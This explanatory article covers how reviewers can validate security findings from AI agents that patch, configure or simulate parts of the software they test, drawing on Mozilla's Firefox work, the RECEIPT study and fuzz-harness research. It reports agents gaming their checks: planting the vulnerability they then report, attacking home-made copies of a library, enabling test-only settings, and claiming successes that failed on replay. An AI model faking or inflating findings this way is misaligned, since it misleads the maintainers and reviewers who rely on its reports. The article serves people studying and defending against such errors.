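# Validating Findings from Red-Team Agents That Can Alter the System Under Test

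## What it means for a testing agent to change its target

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now do a good deal of this work on software, and some of them test other AI models. To demonstrate a flaw, an agent will often write test code, patch the source, switch settings or simulate a missing machine or person. It then gives a reviewer a finding, which is a claim that the target has a particular flaw, together with the evidence. The target is the system as its users run it, but the evidence comes from an altered version. The reviewer therefore has to work out whether the target has the flaw or whether it is an artifact, an apparent flaw that exists only because of the test set-up.

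Mozilla's Firefox browser provides an example of an alteration that did no harm. Firefox runs the code of web pages inside a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so that an attacker who takes over that process still cannot reach the rest of the computer. A flaw that lets the attacker out of the sandbox matters only once the sandboxed process has been compromised. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an AI model hunting for such flaws may therefore patch the Firefox source, as long as the patched code runs only in the sandboxed process. The patch imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process. In one escape Mozilla lists, a compromised page process could disrupt the memory bookkeeping of the more privileged main process, which then kept using memory it had already released. Even when a patch simulates the attacker in such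 a test, the memory error is in Firefox's own code.

In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) describe a very different kind of edit. They set Claude Code, a coding agent, to look for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets text submitted by an attacker run as program code in another visitor's browser. The agent had the source code and a command line on the server, and one version of the experiment counted a success whenever the hostile script ran in a real browser. The agent often bypassed the application, for example by writing the script straight into the database. Its tampering also included adding a file to the running application that introduced the vulnerability it then reported. Across 27 applications it claimed 111 vulnerabilities, and 10 were real. Deleting a check that had kept hostile text out would also have introduced a vulnerability.

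### The basic concepts

A bug is any fault that makes a program behave differently from how its developers intended. It is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to break a protection the program is supposed to provide. Mozilla, for instance, does not count a safe crash of the process that displays a web page as a security issue.

Where the line falls depends on the threat model, which states what a project assumes an attacker controls and what it promises to protect. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, promises, among other things, that one ordinary user cannot read another's memory, but it promises nothing against a user who already has full administrator rights. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed the page because automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which should have been reported as ordinary bugs.

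The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 45 AI-reported findings (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Only 11 percent held up as vulnerabilities. Thirty-six (80 percent) were just bugs, compared with about 43 percent of vulnerability reports in general earlier that year. Three were not even bugs, and following the advice in another would have created the vulnerability it warned of. The developer still thought the reports were of high quality, but that they used the word "vulnerability" much too readily, and notes elsewhere on the site that human reporters also misjudge the line between bugs and vulnerabilities.

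The usual evidence for a finding is a proof of concept, an input or program meant to show the flaw in action. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof of concept to start from a public entry point of the program, trigger the vulnerable behaviour and produce an observable signal. A success check, or oracle, is the rule or program that decides whether that signal counts. In a simple oracle described in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), the tester plants a hard-to-guess string where an attacker should not be able to read it, and treats the agent's possession of the string as proof that it got in. This works well when the agent sees the application only from outside, but an agent with a command line on the server could just open the file containing the string.

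Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but most functions need more structured input, so testers write a harness, which is code that feeds the inputs to the part under test. They also tend to build the test version with a sanitizer, most often AddressSanitizer, which reports memory errors as they happen. Without one, a program may read past the end of a buffer and keep running normally.

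A false positive is an alarm with no flaw behind it. A false negative is a real flaw that raises no alarm, or that a reviewer throws out. Dolan-Gavitt stresses that vulnerabilities are rare and that rarity makes false positives common, which a little arithmetic bears out. Suppose that 10 places in 1,000 hold a flaw, and that a check catches all ten but also wrongly flags one sound place in twenty. It raises about 50 false alarms alongside the 10 true ones. In the notation of probability:

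P(flaw | alarm) = P(alarm | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(alarm) = (1 × 0.01) / 0.0595 ≈ 0.17

So even if a check correctly passes 95 percent of sound code, five out of six of its alarms are false. But requiring stricter proof can cause real flaws to be dismissed. Mozilla treats memory errors reported by AddressSanitizer as serious without waiting for a working attack, partly because wrongly judging one "not exploitable" would leave a dangerous flaw in place.

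### The kinds of change

The alterations run from additions that barely touch the target's behaviour to wholesale substitutes for it.

- A build with a sanitizer. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), the agent tries its inputs on a build whose sanitizer matches the type of flaw in the report.
- A harness that calls an internal function. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, give the example of a harness that passes random bytes directly to an image-decoding routine deep inside the library LibRaw.
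- Patched source. One Firefox test patches the colour picker, because a script cannot otherwise make the choice that a person would make with the mouse.
- A changed setting, such as switching on fault injection, a Linux debugging feature that makes operations fail on purpose.
- A simulated network or user. Another Firefox test intercepts the calls that look up internet addresses, and answers them as a malicious address server would.
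- A target with defences removed. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether one of them could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks, in an environment from which the testers had taken out the sandbox.
- A scenario written for an AI model, say an invented office with e-mails and files, in which an agent watches whether the model lies to its employer. Here the target is the model, and the artifact to worry about is conduct that only the invention brings out.

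The type of change does not determine whether a finding is sound. For example, the Linux kernel documentation does not count a problem as a vulnerability if it arises only while the kernel's own sanitizer, KASAN, is running. Yet a sanitizer seems to be the safest item on the list, since it mostly reveals errors the program would make anyway.

A harness can cause misleading crashes by violating preconditions, the conditions that must be true before a piece of code runs. The LibRaw routine requires a well-formed image object but does not check that it has received one. The harness gives it a buffer of any size from 0 to 2,048 bytes, and if the buffer is too small, the routine reads invalid memory and crashes. If every real caller in LibRaw passes a proper object, no user will see that crash. Amusuo and colleagues evaluated Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a system of agents that writes such harnesses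 in bulk. It produced 4,835 crashes from 1,555 functions, and they report that 70 percent of the crashes were false positives. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that harnesses use public interfaces rather than internal code that skips validation. Some tools skip validation deliberately. The fuzzer T-Fuzz, for example, removes checks from the program to reach the code behind them.

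Agents also replace the target, which is more drastic than editing it. Gezgin and colleagues asked agents for proofs of concept against 20 known flaws in Java projects. For a flaw in a library that unpacks archives, one agent wrote its own unpacking routine with the same weakness and demonstrated the attack on that, without ever running the library's routine. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the automatic success check, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code. Such copies explain only part of the difference, because some agents had worked from a poor description of the flaw or followed the wrong path through the program. Even 65 may overstate the number of successful attacks, since reaching the vulnerable code does not prove that an attack worked.

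Telling an agent that it has changed its target may not help much. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system in which one agent installs a vulnerable program and another checks the work for mock projects and for vulnerabilities deliberately injected to make the attack easier. The reviewer's comments usually resolved small faults in one round, but mock projects remained after five rounds.

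### Why agents have this freedom

Despite that record, there is a case for letting agents make some changes, because an agent that can only read code cannot test its suspicions. Mozilla had earlier models examine high-risk code without running anything, and found that false positives made the method impractical on a large scale. Results improved with more capable models and an agent framework that lets a model write and run a test case, so that it can drop a plausible suspicion that does not reproduce.

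Access also determines how much of a target an agent can reach. Lyu and colleagues ran three conventional scanners, which probe a web application from outside, on 50 applications. The best scanner failed to get beyond start-up, login and health-check pages on 19 of them, and none of the three found a real flaw. The agent with source code and a command line could exercise all 50. It largely abused the same privileges that gave it this reach, so the Berkeley group left it free to explore and restricted the later replay instead.

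Some flaws can be demonstrated only if the tester simulates part of the attack. To demonstrate a sandbox escape without simulation, a tester would first need a separate flaw that takes over the sandboxed process, and working attacks are expensive to develop. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, to turn Firefox flaws it had already found into attacks that could read and write files. It produced two, and both worked only with the sandbox removed. Newer models are more capable, so this result probably understates what models can do now. But by those numbers, a rule that accepted only complete attacks on an unmodified browser would have left nearly all the flaws unproven, including the 14 that Mozilla rated high-severity.

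### Three questions for the reviewer

If changes are to be allowed, the reviewer needs to ask of each finding:

1. Is the signal real?
2. Does the flaw exist in the unmodified target?
3. Does it matter under the target's threat model?

A success check's signal is real if the event it reports took place and the flaw caused it. When Lyu and colleagues let their agent judge its own work on the 50 applications, it reported 27 vulnerabilities, 17 of which failed on replay. In most of these cases, the agent had fetched a page, seen its own text in the reply and taken that for success, though no browser had run anything. One of the Java proofs of concept printed a success message whether or not the attack had worked.

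The agent can still be the cause of a genuine crash. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, found proofs of concept that force the corruption themselves and so crash any version of the program, fixed or not. The LibRaw crash is a subtler case because the agent did not change the library's code. That code is present in the target, but the failure may not be reachable, meaning that an attacker may be unable to trigger it from an entry point they control while the program's own checks are in place.

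A flaw can also be real and present but have no consequence for security. One maintainer's essay, *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, describes a report about a web application that serves files from a public folder. According to the report, visitors can read the system's password file if the folder contains a link to it. That is true, but the application is working as intended, and the fault lies with whoever put the link there.

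In the experiment with the 111 claims, Lyu and colleagues added their safeguards one at a time, which gives some measure of how much each question contributes.

| Safeguards in place | Claims accepted | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A real browser must run the script | 111 | 10 |
| Also, replay on a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 |
| Also, no agent-written code in the victim's browser | 32 | 14 |
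| Also, only the privileges a real attacker would have | 14 | 14 |

Even after the script had run in an untampered browser on an unmodified application (third row), 18 of the 32 claims were not vulnerabilities, typically because the "attacker" was a trusted administrator. These results cover one agent and one class of flaw, so the proportions may not carry over to other software.

The answer to the threat-model question also depends on the project. The Linux kernel documentation places a bug among the "only weaknesses" if it lets an attacker break one protection only after breaking another, while Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* puts sandbox escapes that assume a hijacked page process in its highest reward category.

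## Agreeing beforehand which changes are allowed

A project that has written down what it assumes about attackers can decide before testing starts which edits an agent may make. Before its 2026 search for flaws in Firefox, Mozilla ruled that a model demonstrating a sandbox escape could patch only code that runs in the sandboxed process.

### Why the patch leaves the finding valid

Web pages run in sandboxed processes that Mozilla calls content processes. These send messages to the parent process, which has the user's full privileges, to request actions they cannot perform themselves. In a typical sandbox escape, a hijacked content process sends messages that the parent process handles wrongly.

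The reasoning behind the rule goes like this:

1. The threat model assumes that an attacker has already used some other bug to run machine code of their choice in a content process.
2. That attacker no longer has to follow the program Mozilla wrote for the process. They can skip its checks and send the parent process messages that the original program would never send.
3. Patching the content process so that it sends those messages has the same effect.
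4. The parent process handles the messages with the same code that every Firefox user runs. If it then corrupts its own memory, the fault lies in that code.

The second step is why an agent may even delete a security check. A 2026 report in Mozilla's bug tracker concerns the exceptions that Firefox stores when a user decides to trust a website's faulty certificate. Firefox limited which pages could add an exception, but it checked this only in the content process. An attacker who hijacks that process can bypass the check by messaging the parent process directly, so deleting the check in a test removes nothing that would have stopped them. If the check had been in the parent process, deleting it would have created a flaw that users' copies of Firefox do not have.

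Whether a patch is allowed depends on which process runs the patched code, regardless of which file contains it. The parent process and the process being patched load much of the same code, so a careless change to a shared function would alter the parent as well. The operating system must also keep confining the patched process, or the patch would give the tester more access than a real attacker gets.

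Mozilla's logs contain some evidence that Firefox's real defences stayed in place during the tests. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering in the parent process with prototypes, the objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default. The AI models tried the same attack many times, and the freeze stopped them. An agent with permission to edit the parent process could have unfrozen the prototypes and reported an escape.

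The convention is older than AI bug hunting. In the 2023 bug report *use-after-free in ColorPickerShownCallback*, an outside researcher, sonakkbi, attached a patch "to emulate a compromised content process" and asked Mozilla to apply it before opening the test page. Mozilla fixed the flaw and approved a bounty.

### What each change stands for

That rule covers sandbox escapes, but some of the bugs Mozilla disclosed needed a different kind of change. For each bug, a reviewer can ask what the change represents and whether an attacker could cause it without the tester's help.

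Bug 2021894, the memory-bookkeeping error mentioned earlier, fits the rule closely. It occurs in IndexedDB, a database that web pages use to store data on the user's computer. The parent process counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A compromised content process could make the count wrong by exploiting the timing of its messages. The test simulated the attacker's control over these messages. Mozilla's bounty rules treat direct messages of this kind as "an expected attack vector", not merely a testing scenario. The test, which the model wrote, also triggered the bug reliably. This matters because bugs that depend on timing can be unreliable, and Mozilla's *Severity Ratings* gives unreliable browser crashes at most a moderate rating unless the attacker can keep trying.

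The test with the simulated address server demonstrated bug 2023958, in which the attacker controls a server but no part of Firefox. The server's false answers made Firefox repeat a query over a different network protocol, which it rarely does. While parsing the result, Firefox's parent process read past the end of a buffer and leaked some of its memory.

The justification for this change is that Firefox has to handle replies from servers its users do not control. The rule about sandboxed code does not justify it, since the false answers presumably enter the parent process directly. In normal use, the system functions that the test intercepted sit between the network and the browser, and they may reject or correct a malformed reply. The test is therefore sound only if a real server could get the same data past them.

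Bug 2027298 is the one that needed the patched colour picker. The simulated choice indirectly led Firefox to free memory it was still using, this time in the content process.

That location changes what the patch may do. In a sandbox escape, the tester can rewrite the content process at will because the attacker already controls it. Here the attacker does not control it yet, and the bug might be a way to take it over, so a patch with the same freedom would assume what the test was meant to prove. The colour-picker patch may therefore do only what a user's click would do. sonakkbi's 2023 patch also concerned the colour picker, but it could change more because it simulated a hijacked process and the memory error was in the parent.

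A simulated user also raises the question of how likely a real user is to cooperate. Mozilla lowers a rating from high to moderate if the victim must do something unusual or complicated. Choosing a colour on a page that prompts for one does not seem unusual.

### The bounty rules

Mozilla describes the rules of its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, as similar to those for its AI model. The bounty rules even allow a researcher to plant a vulnerability. Firefox isolates some third-party libraries inside a process so that a flaw in one of them cannot damage the surrounding code. To test this isolation, a researcher may add a memory error to a library, but must then use it to break through, either by running code in the surrounding process or by making the library produce output that leads Firefox to make a wrong security decision.

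The web-testing agent that Lyu and colleagues studied also added a vulnerability to its target, but it reported that vulnerability as its finding. In Mozilla's scheme, the planted error represents a library bug that an attacker might one day find, and the finding is the gap in the isolation. Bug 2029813 is one such gap, in the code that checks values as Firefox copies them out of an isolated library.

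Bug 2023817 depends on a similar assumption, though nobody had to plant anything. A hijacked content process could send the parent process any image to use as desktop wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. An attacker could escape the sandbox this way only if the image decoder also had a flaw, which Mozilla describes as hypothetical.

Firefox's bounty rules pay less for findings that rely on some kinds of help. A researcher who defeats one of the browser's listed protections using privileged test access can earn up to $3,000. Doing so without that access earns the normal reward for the vulnerability plus a 50% bonus. The rules don't reduce the reward for an attack that starts with a message from a hijacked content process, so a full sandbox escape can earn up to $20,000 even though it assumes the hijacking.

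Allowing a tester to simulate an attacker does not settle how much the result is worth. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) narrowed the term "sandbox escape" to attacks that gain control of a more privileged process outside any sandbox. Reading that process's memory is no longer enough, so the leak in the address-lookup bug would not qualify by itself. In another report, a researcher used a Firefox test tool to simulate a hijacked content process, citing Mozilla's threat model as justification. Mozilla's reviewer thought the result might be serious but doubted that it was a sandbox escape, because it did not give the attacker the parent process's privileges.

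### What the 271 bugs are

Mozilla built the agent framework on top of its existing fuzzing system after fixing a first batch of bugs that Anthropic sent in February 2026. Engineers first watched Claude Opus 4.6 look for sandbox escapes in a terminal, and adjusted the prompts and program logic as they went. Later they ran many jobs at once, each in a temporary virtual machine and assigned one source file. They essentially told the model that this part of the code had a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case.

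Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described how Mozilla contained the agents' edits in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Each virtual machine had its own copy of the source code and could not publish changes. At the end of a job, the system wrote the findings to an internal database and destroyed the machine. The patches never entered the official Firefox source, and Mozilla published them nowhere outside its bug tracker. These measures are mainly meant to keep weakened code away from users, but they also help reviewers, because a job cannot inherit edits from the one before it and anyone with access to a bug report can inspect the attached patch.

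By Mozilla's count, Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150:

| Rating | Bugs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sec-high | 180 | Normal browsing can trigger the flaw |
| sec-moderate | 80 | Would be high, but the victim must take unusual and complex steps |
| sec-low | 11 | A nuisance, far from causing harm |

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. People outside Mozilla had reported 41 of the April bugs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since sent Mozilla 81 more vulnerabilities with suggested fixes.

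Public advisories were a poor way to check the April figure. Mozilla had grouped the bugs its own staff and tools found under three CVE numbers, which are public vulnerability identifiers. Those three entries covered 316 bugs, because they also included bugs from fuzzing, manual inspection and other AI models. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. They also warn that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security, since vendors don't have to assign numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

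A reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) pointed out that most of the 271 were vulnerabilities but not zero-days, a word that many people reserve for flaws attackers exploit before a fix exists. A more serious complaint is that a crash in a test build is not yet a working attack.

Mozilla acknowledges that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must chain several together to get through successive layers of defence. It still rates memory errors sec-high based on the type of crash, because it assumes an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. It does this partly to avoid dismissing a dangerous bug, but mainly to give engineers more time to find and fix other bugs instead of building exploits.

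The 180 sec-high bugs are therefore mostly errors of a dangerous type, and nobody knows how many of them an attacker could use. Anthropic's earlier exploit tests produced only two working attacks, even with the sandbox removed, which suggests the number could be small. But by October 2026, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues had used a freely downloadable model to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Mozilla's assumption looks sensible for a company deciding what to fix, but anyone using the count of 271 to measure an AI model's skill at attacking browsers would need other evidence.

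Rating by crash type makes the rules on edits more important, because a crash in a modified build may rely on a condition that only the tester supplied, and the crash alone may not reveal this. A complete attack on an unmodified browser would fail if it relied on such a condition.

### Where the false positives came from

Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. In most of them, the agent had triggered an otherwise valid issue by changing a precondition in a way that an ordinary web page cannot, for example by enabling a preference meant for testing or calling a private programming interface.

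AddressSanitizer cannot catch such mistakes, because the memory error is real. Grinstead's account suggests why an agent might make them. He explained that memory errors are easy to validate because AddressSanitizer either reports one or does not, and if it does not, "you tell the agent to keep working until it does". That instruction gives an agent an incentive to switch on whatever makes a crash possible.

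Fourteen false positives beside 271 real bugs would be a false positive rate of just under 5 percent. The true rate could be lower, because the same pipeline had found roughly 70 more of the bugs fixed in April. It could be higher, because the figure comes from Mozilla and includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Amusuo and colleagues reported a far higher rate, 70 percent, for crashes from automatically written harnesses, but those were raw crashes, while Mozilla's figure describes what was left after filtering.

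After each false positive, Mozilla updated the agent framework to prevent similar ones. One of its public reports, *IndexedDB heap use-after-free*, gives an idea of the checks involved. An automated account filed the report, which includes a verifier's verdict. The verifier approved the finding because web content alone could trigger the error, with no patches, preferences or external services, and it listed no concerns.

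Yet the test case did call functions that exist for fuzzing and that a web page would not have, to make Firefox clean up unused memory at a convenient moment. According to a later comment on the report, this did not matter, because the faulty code is active by default and Firefox's ordinary clean-up after a page reload would produce the same state. The functions only made the timing dependable. The report also carries the tag "prefs-checked". Still, the verifier's verdict had not mentioned whether the functions mattered, and it took a second look to settle that.

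Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ*, a configuration counts as supported if users can set it on the normal preferences page or if it is enabled by default in a current version of Firefox, including the Nightly and Beta test versions. A setting that users can reach only through the advanced configuration page typically does not count. Mozilla may still rate a bug that depends on such a setting sec-high for its own purposes, but it will usually pay a reduced bounty or none. When an agent changes a Firefox setting, the validity of its finding can therefore depend on where users can access that setting.

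### An invalid demonstration of a real flaw

Changed preconditions can also invalidate a demonstration of an undisputed flaw. In December 2025, the makers of React, a widely used library for building web applications, released a fix for a critical vulnerability in its server-side code, known as React2Shell. Supposed proofs of concept were spreading within a day. Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of them were not genuine.

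They worked only if the application's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions on the server. Such a server would be unsafe with or without the React flaw. The real vulnerability did not depend on that mistake. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, manages the list of functions that visitors can call, and the dangerous ones are not on it.

The people who ran these demonstrations, like Mozilla's model, prepared the target before attacking it. But a patched content process represents a step the attacker is presumed to have already taken, while the exposed functions represented a developer's mistake that an attacker cannot cause.

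Davidson worried more about false reassurance than false alarms. Someone who tried one of these programs on their own server and saw it fail might conclude the server was safe when it was still open to the real attack. Publications and some vulnerability databases had already referred to many of the invalid versions. A genuine proof of concept began circulating about 30 hours after the flaw became public.

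## Checking the harness the agent wrote

The LibRaw crash came from a faulty harness, although the agent had not changed the library. Any agent that fuzzes a library faces this risk, because library code runs only when another program, here the harness, calls it.

### How a faulty harness crashes sound code

Many widely used libraries use the language C, whose functions often rely on the caller to meet their preconditions. Sherman and Nagy, in *No Harness, No Problem*, studied crashes in libGEOS, a geometry library, that came from harnesses written by an automatic tool named Hopper. The harnesses went wrong in several ways:

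- One created a reader object, destroyed it, and then passed it to another clean-up function, which freed the same memory again.
- Another asked for a collection of six shapes but supplied only one. The library refused and returned NULL, C's marker for "no object". The harness did not check for NULL and went on using the shape, which was by then corrupt.
- Others never registered an error handler, the function that libGEOS calls when it detects a problem. Once the researchers added one, the crashes disappeared.

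A harness may also skip the library's setup routine, so that later calls read uninitialized memory. Or it may call an internal function directly and bypass the checks that normally run before it, as in the LibRaw crash.

When AddressSanitizer catches a bad memory access, it stops the program and prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at that moment. The functions that touched the bad memory come at the top, and in these examples they belong to libGEOS, so the crash report points at the library. The harness appears further down. In the case of the corrupt shape, the call that did the damage had already returned, so the trace does not list it. A reviewer who opens the source at the top entry may find code that uses a pointer without checking it, which looks like a bug but is often normal in C.

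A real bug can produce a very similar report. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* describes a crash that occurred while ICU, a library for handling text in many languages, was destroying an object. The caller had used ICU correctly. ICU's code had stopped partway through building the object and left some pointers unset, and its clean-up code then tried to free whatever they pointed to. ICU's developers fixed the error. To tell this crash from the libGEOS ones, a reviewer has to know what each library requires of its callers.

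### The four principles

FuzzingBrain (2026), a team at Texas A&M University that uses AI agents to write harnesses, has set out four principles that every harness must satisfy:

1. The harness must have no bugs of its own. It has to initialise its variables, release the memory it takes, pass the fuzzer's bytes on to the library, and carry nothing over from one input to the next.
2. It must keep to the library's usage contract, meaning the rules about call order, valid arguments, return values and clean-up.
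3. It must respect the security boundary between the library's public functions and its internal ones. A harness that directly calls the internal routine for image headers in libpng, for example, can cause crashes that no PNG file could cause.
4. It must start from a real attack surface: current, public code that can reach operations capable of corrupting memory. A harness for a logging helper can satisfy the other principles and run forever without finding anything.

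The team breaks the rules on harness bugs and the usage contract into 16 smaller checks. One requires the harness to call the real library routine instead of a copy. This check would rule out the home-made unpacking routine that an agent attacked in Gezgin and colleagues' Java tests.

The team's paper also gives the principles mathematical definitions. Let T(b) be the list of library calls, with their exact arguments, that harness H makes on input b. The harness is correct if, for every sequence of inputs b₁, …, bₙ:

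no crash when each T(bᵢ) runs alone in a fresh process ⇒ no crash when H handles b₁, …, bₙ in one process

If the library calls are harmless when run alone but the harness crashes, the fault must be in the harness. But the formula misses the most confusing kind of mistake. Suppose the harness gives the library a buffer that is too small. The same calls will also crash when run alone, so the condition on the left is false and the formula holds even though the harness is at fault. The team relies on the 16 checks to catch such cases and acknowledges that the checks only approximate the definitions.

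The definition of the security boundary is also hard to apply. A crash respects the boundary if some harness can cause a crash at the same place in the library while using only public functions, and using them properly. Finding one such harness proves this, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, so a reviewer who then dismisses the crash may be dismissing a real flaw.

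FuzzingBrain does not rely on a language model alone for boundary questions, because the model tends to reject anything that looks internal and gives a different reason each time. In the blog's account, the model proposes entry points, a map of function calls shows what they can reach, and an experienced reviewer decides borderline cases. The system in the paper, however, falls back on the model's judgement when it cannot build such a map, as with the Java and JavaScript projects the team tested.

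Before fuzzing starts, the agent also tries to break its own harness. It picks the checks that the code seems most likely to fail and writes an input aimed at each, such as one shorter than the library's minimum. A debugger shows whether the input reaches the target function, and sanitizers show whether anything crashes. In a test on 100 library functions, the system produced 96 working harnesses with this step and 84 without it. The 12 harnesses that failed without the step all compiled and ran, but never reached the code they were meant to test.

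### Following a crash through the trace

Some mistakes appear only after hours of fuzzing, so the team applies the principles again to each crash. This time the reviewer ignores the rest of the harness and reads only the path that led to the crash. FuzzingBrain starts at the harness's entry function and works through the trace towards the crash, asking at each function call:

- Does the harness use an uninitialised variable or a freed pointer here, and did the fuzzer's bytes get this far without the harness overwriting them?
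- Does the harness call the library's functions in the right order, on objects in the right state and with legal arguments?
- Does the path enter an internal function or skip validation that a real entry point would have performed?
- Does the entry function still belong to the public interface, or is it an old demonstration that no longer ships?

If any answer is unfavourable, the team drops the crash and records why. The team would drop the libGEOS double free almost at once, because the harness passes on a pointer to an object it has already destroyed. This is both a harness bug and a breach of the usage contract, and by convention the team counts such cases as breaches of contract. The team would keep the ICU crash, because the bad pointers came from ICU.

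The team's main example of a broken usage contract never crashed, so it produced no crash trace to read. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, was running a harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes the text format YAML. The harness was meant to read a YAML document, write it out again, and check that the second version matched the first. After reading each piece of the document, it copied the piece with a helper function that returns 1 for success. The harness treated 1 as failure, so it stopped after the first successful copy and never reached the writing code.

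The harness still compiled and ran, and the fuzzer kept reporting new coverage, meaning its inputs were reaching new parts of the code. According to FuzzingBrain, nobody noticed the mistake for years. The fix was a single exclamation mark, which reverses a test in C. With the fix, the number of distinct jumps between pieces of code that the fuzzer observed in a one-minute run rose from 166 to 2,479. The blog classifies the mistake as a breach of the usage contract, while the paper calls it a bug in the harness's own logic. The categories are therefore not always clear-cut, but either kind of mistake is enough to reject a harness.

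The libyaml harness was one of 586 the team audited across 70 projects. The projects' own maintainers or senior contributors had written most of the harnesses. The team found 53 faults, and the maintainers confirmed 45. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses produced false crashes. Two others had kept the fuzzer from finding real bugs. One of these, for the encryption library OpenSSL, called functions in the wrong order, so it never ran the cipher code it was meant to test. Within seconds of the repair, the fuzzer found that the code could read past the end of a buffer, a bug that had been there for more than 25 years.

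### Reproducing the crash twice

A harness can look correct and still put a library into a state that no ordinary program would, so the team requires two further reproductions before it reports a crash.

To replay a crash, FuzzingBrain runs the saved input through the original harness several times. Every run must crash with the same functions at the top of the trace. This removes crashes that depend on chance, such as the timing of threads or the contents of an uninitialised variable. It also removes crashes where data left over inside the harness sends the same input down a different path each time. But a replay cannot expose a mistake that the harness repeats on every run, so the libGEOS harness that freed its object twice would pass.

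The other reproduction has to happen outside the harness. Many libraries come with a command-line tool, such as dwebp for decoding WebP images. The team rebuilds the tool with AddressSanitizer and gives it the crashing input. Alternatively, it writes a C or C++ program of about 30 lines that uses only the library's public functions. If neither crashes, the team drops the finding. This removes crashes that depend on the harness's private logic, on internal functions, or on objects in states that normal use cannot produce.

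The command-line tool is the better evidence because its developers wrote it for real use. The short program is a new harness, and whoever writes it can repeat the original misunderstanding. For example, the documentation of FlatBuffers, a library for storing structured data, tells callers to verify untrusted data before reading it. A program that skipped this step could crash while calling only public functions, and the fault would still be the caller's. A reviewer therefore has to check the short program against the usage contract too.

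These requirements probably discard some real bugs. FuzzingBrain acknowledges that an unstable crash may come from a real defect, but drops it because a maintainer could not reproduce it reliably. A flaw in a function that the command-line tool never uses could also be missed if the short program fails to set up the right conditions. Verification takes 5 to 60 minutes per crash.

### What the false-positive rate counts

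In April 2026 the team ran its agents on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and the libraries it depends on. In about two weeks they produced 472 harnesses for 58 libraries. FuzzingBrain sent maintainers 30 reports. The maintainers acknowledged 16 and had already fixed seven of those. They rejected three as false positives, and the other 11 were still awaiting review.

The team dropped another 52 candidates before reporting them because the crashes were unstable, came from harness mistakes, or duplicated bugs the team had already reported. Not all 52 were artifacts, so without a breakdown, readers cannot tell how many false findings the checks stopped.

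The blog gives a false-positive rate below 5 percent "across all submissions", but three rejections out of 30 is 10 percent, or 16 percent of the 19 reports maintainers had ruled on. The lower figure covers a longer period. In a summary of its work to date, FuzzingBrain lists 103 reports to 56 projects, with 70 confirmed and 33 still in progress. A rate below 5 percent would allow at most five rejections among the 103, so the three from Chromium could fit, but the confirmed and in-progress reports already add up to 103, which leaves no room for rejections. The rate also counts unjudged reports as correct.

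According to the team, all three rejections came from misreading a project's threat model, and none from a faulty harness. The team now keeps a file of security rules for each library to prevent this.

The paper's more complete count covers 23 projects. The team's agents produced 81 crashes, attributed 44 to their own harnesses, and forwarded the other 37. Another round of fuzzing with better starting inputs added five. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42 reports, rejected two, and had not yet reviewed 11. The two rejections are 4.8 percent of all the reports, which is the rate the paper gives, or 6.5 percent of the 31 with a verdict.

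The paper compares its 4.8 percent rate with 94 percent for NEXZZER, an earlier tool, but NEXZZER's figure is the share of 7,291 crashes that the tool itself filtered out as misuse of the library. The comparable share for the Texas A&M system is 54 percent (44 of 81). Its low final rate therefore depends heavily on sorting crashes correctly, and the agent that sorts them also wrote the harness. Maintainers never saw the 44 crashes it rejected, so none of these figures would include a real flaw among them.

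### Automatic validity checks

Other systems rely on tests that a computer can run without judging what a library's documentation means. Sherman and Nagy's OGHarn, which does not use a language model, builds harnesses by trial and error. It begins with the library's header files, which list the public functions and the types of data they accept. It then adds one call at a time, trying different arguments and inserting a check for errors after calls that return a value. Each change has to pass three tests:

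1. Compilation. The harness must compile.
2. Execution. The harness must run on a small set of sample files, both valid and malformed, without crashing or triggering a sanitizer. Valid files must also produce no error messages.
3. Coverage. Valid files must exercise more of the library's code than malformed ones, and at least one valid file must exercise different code from the rest.

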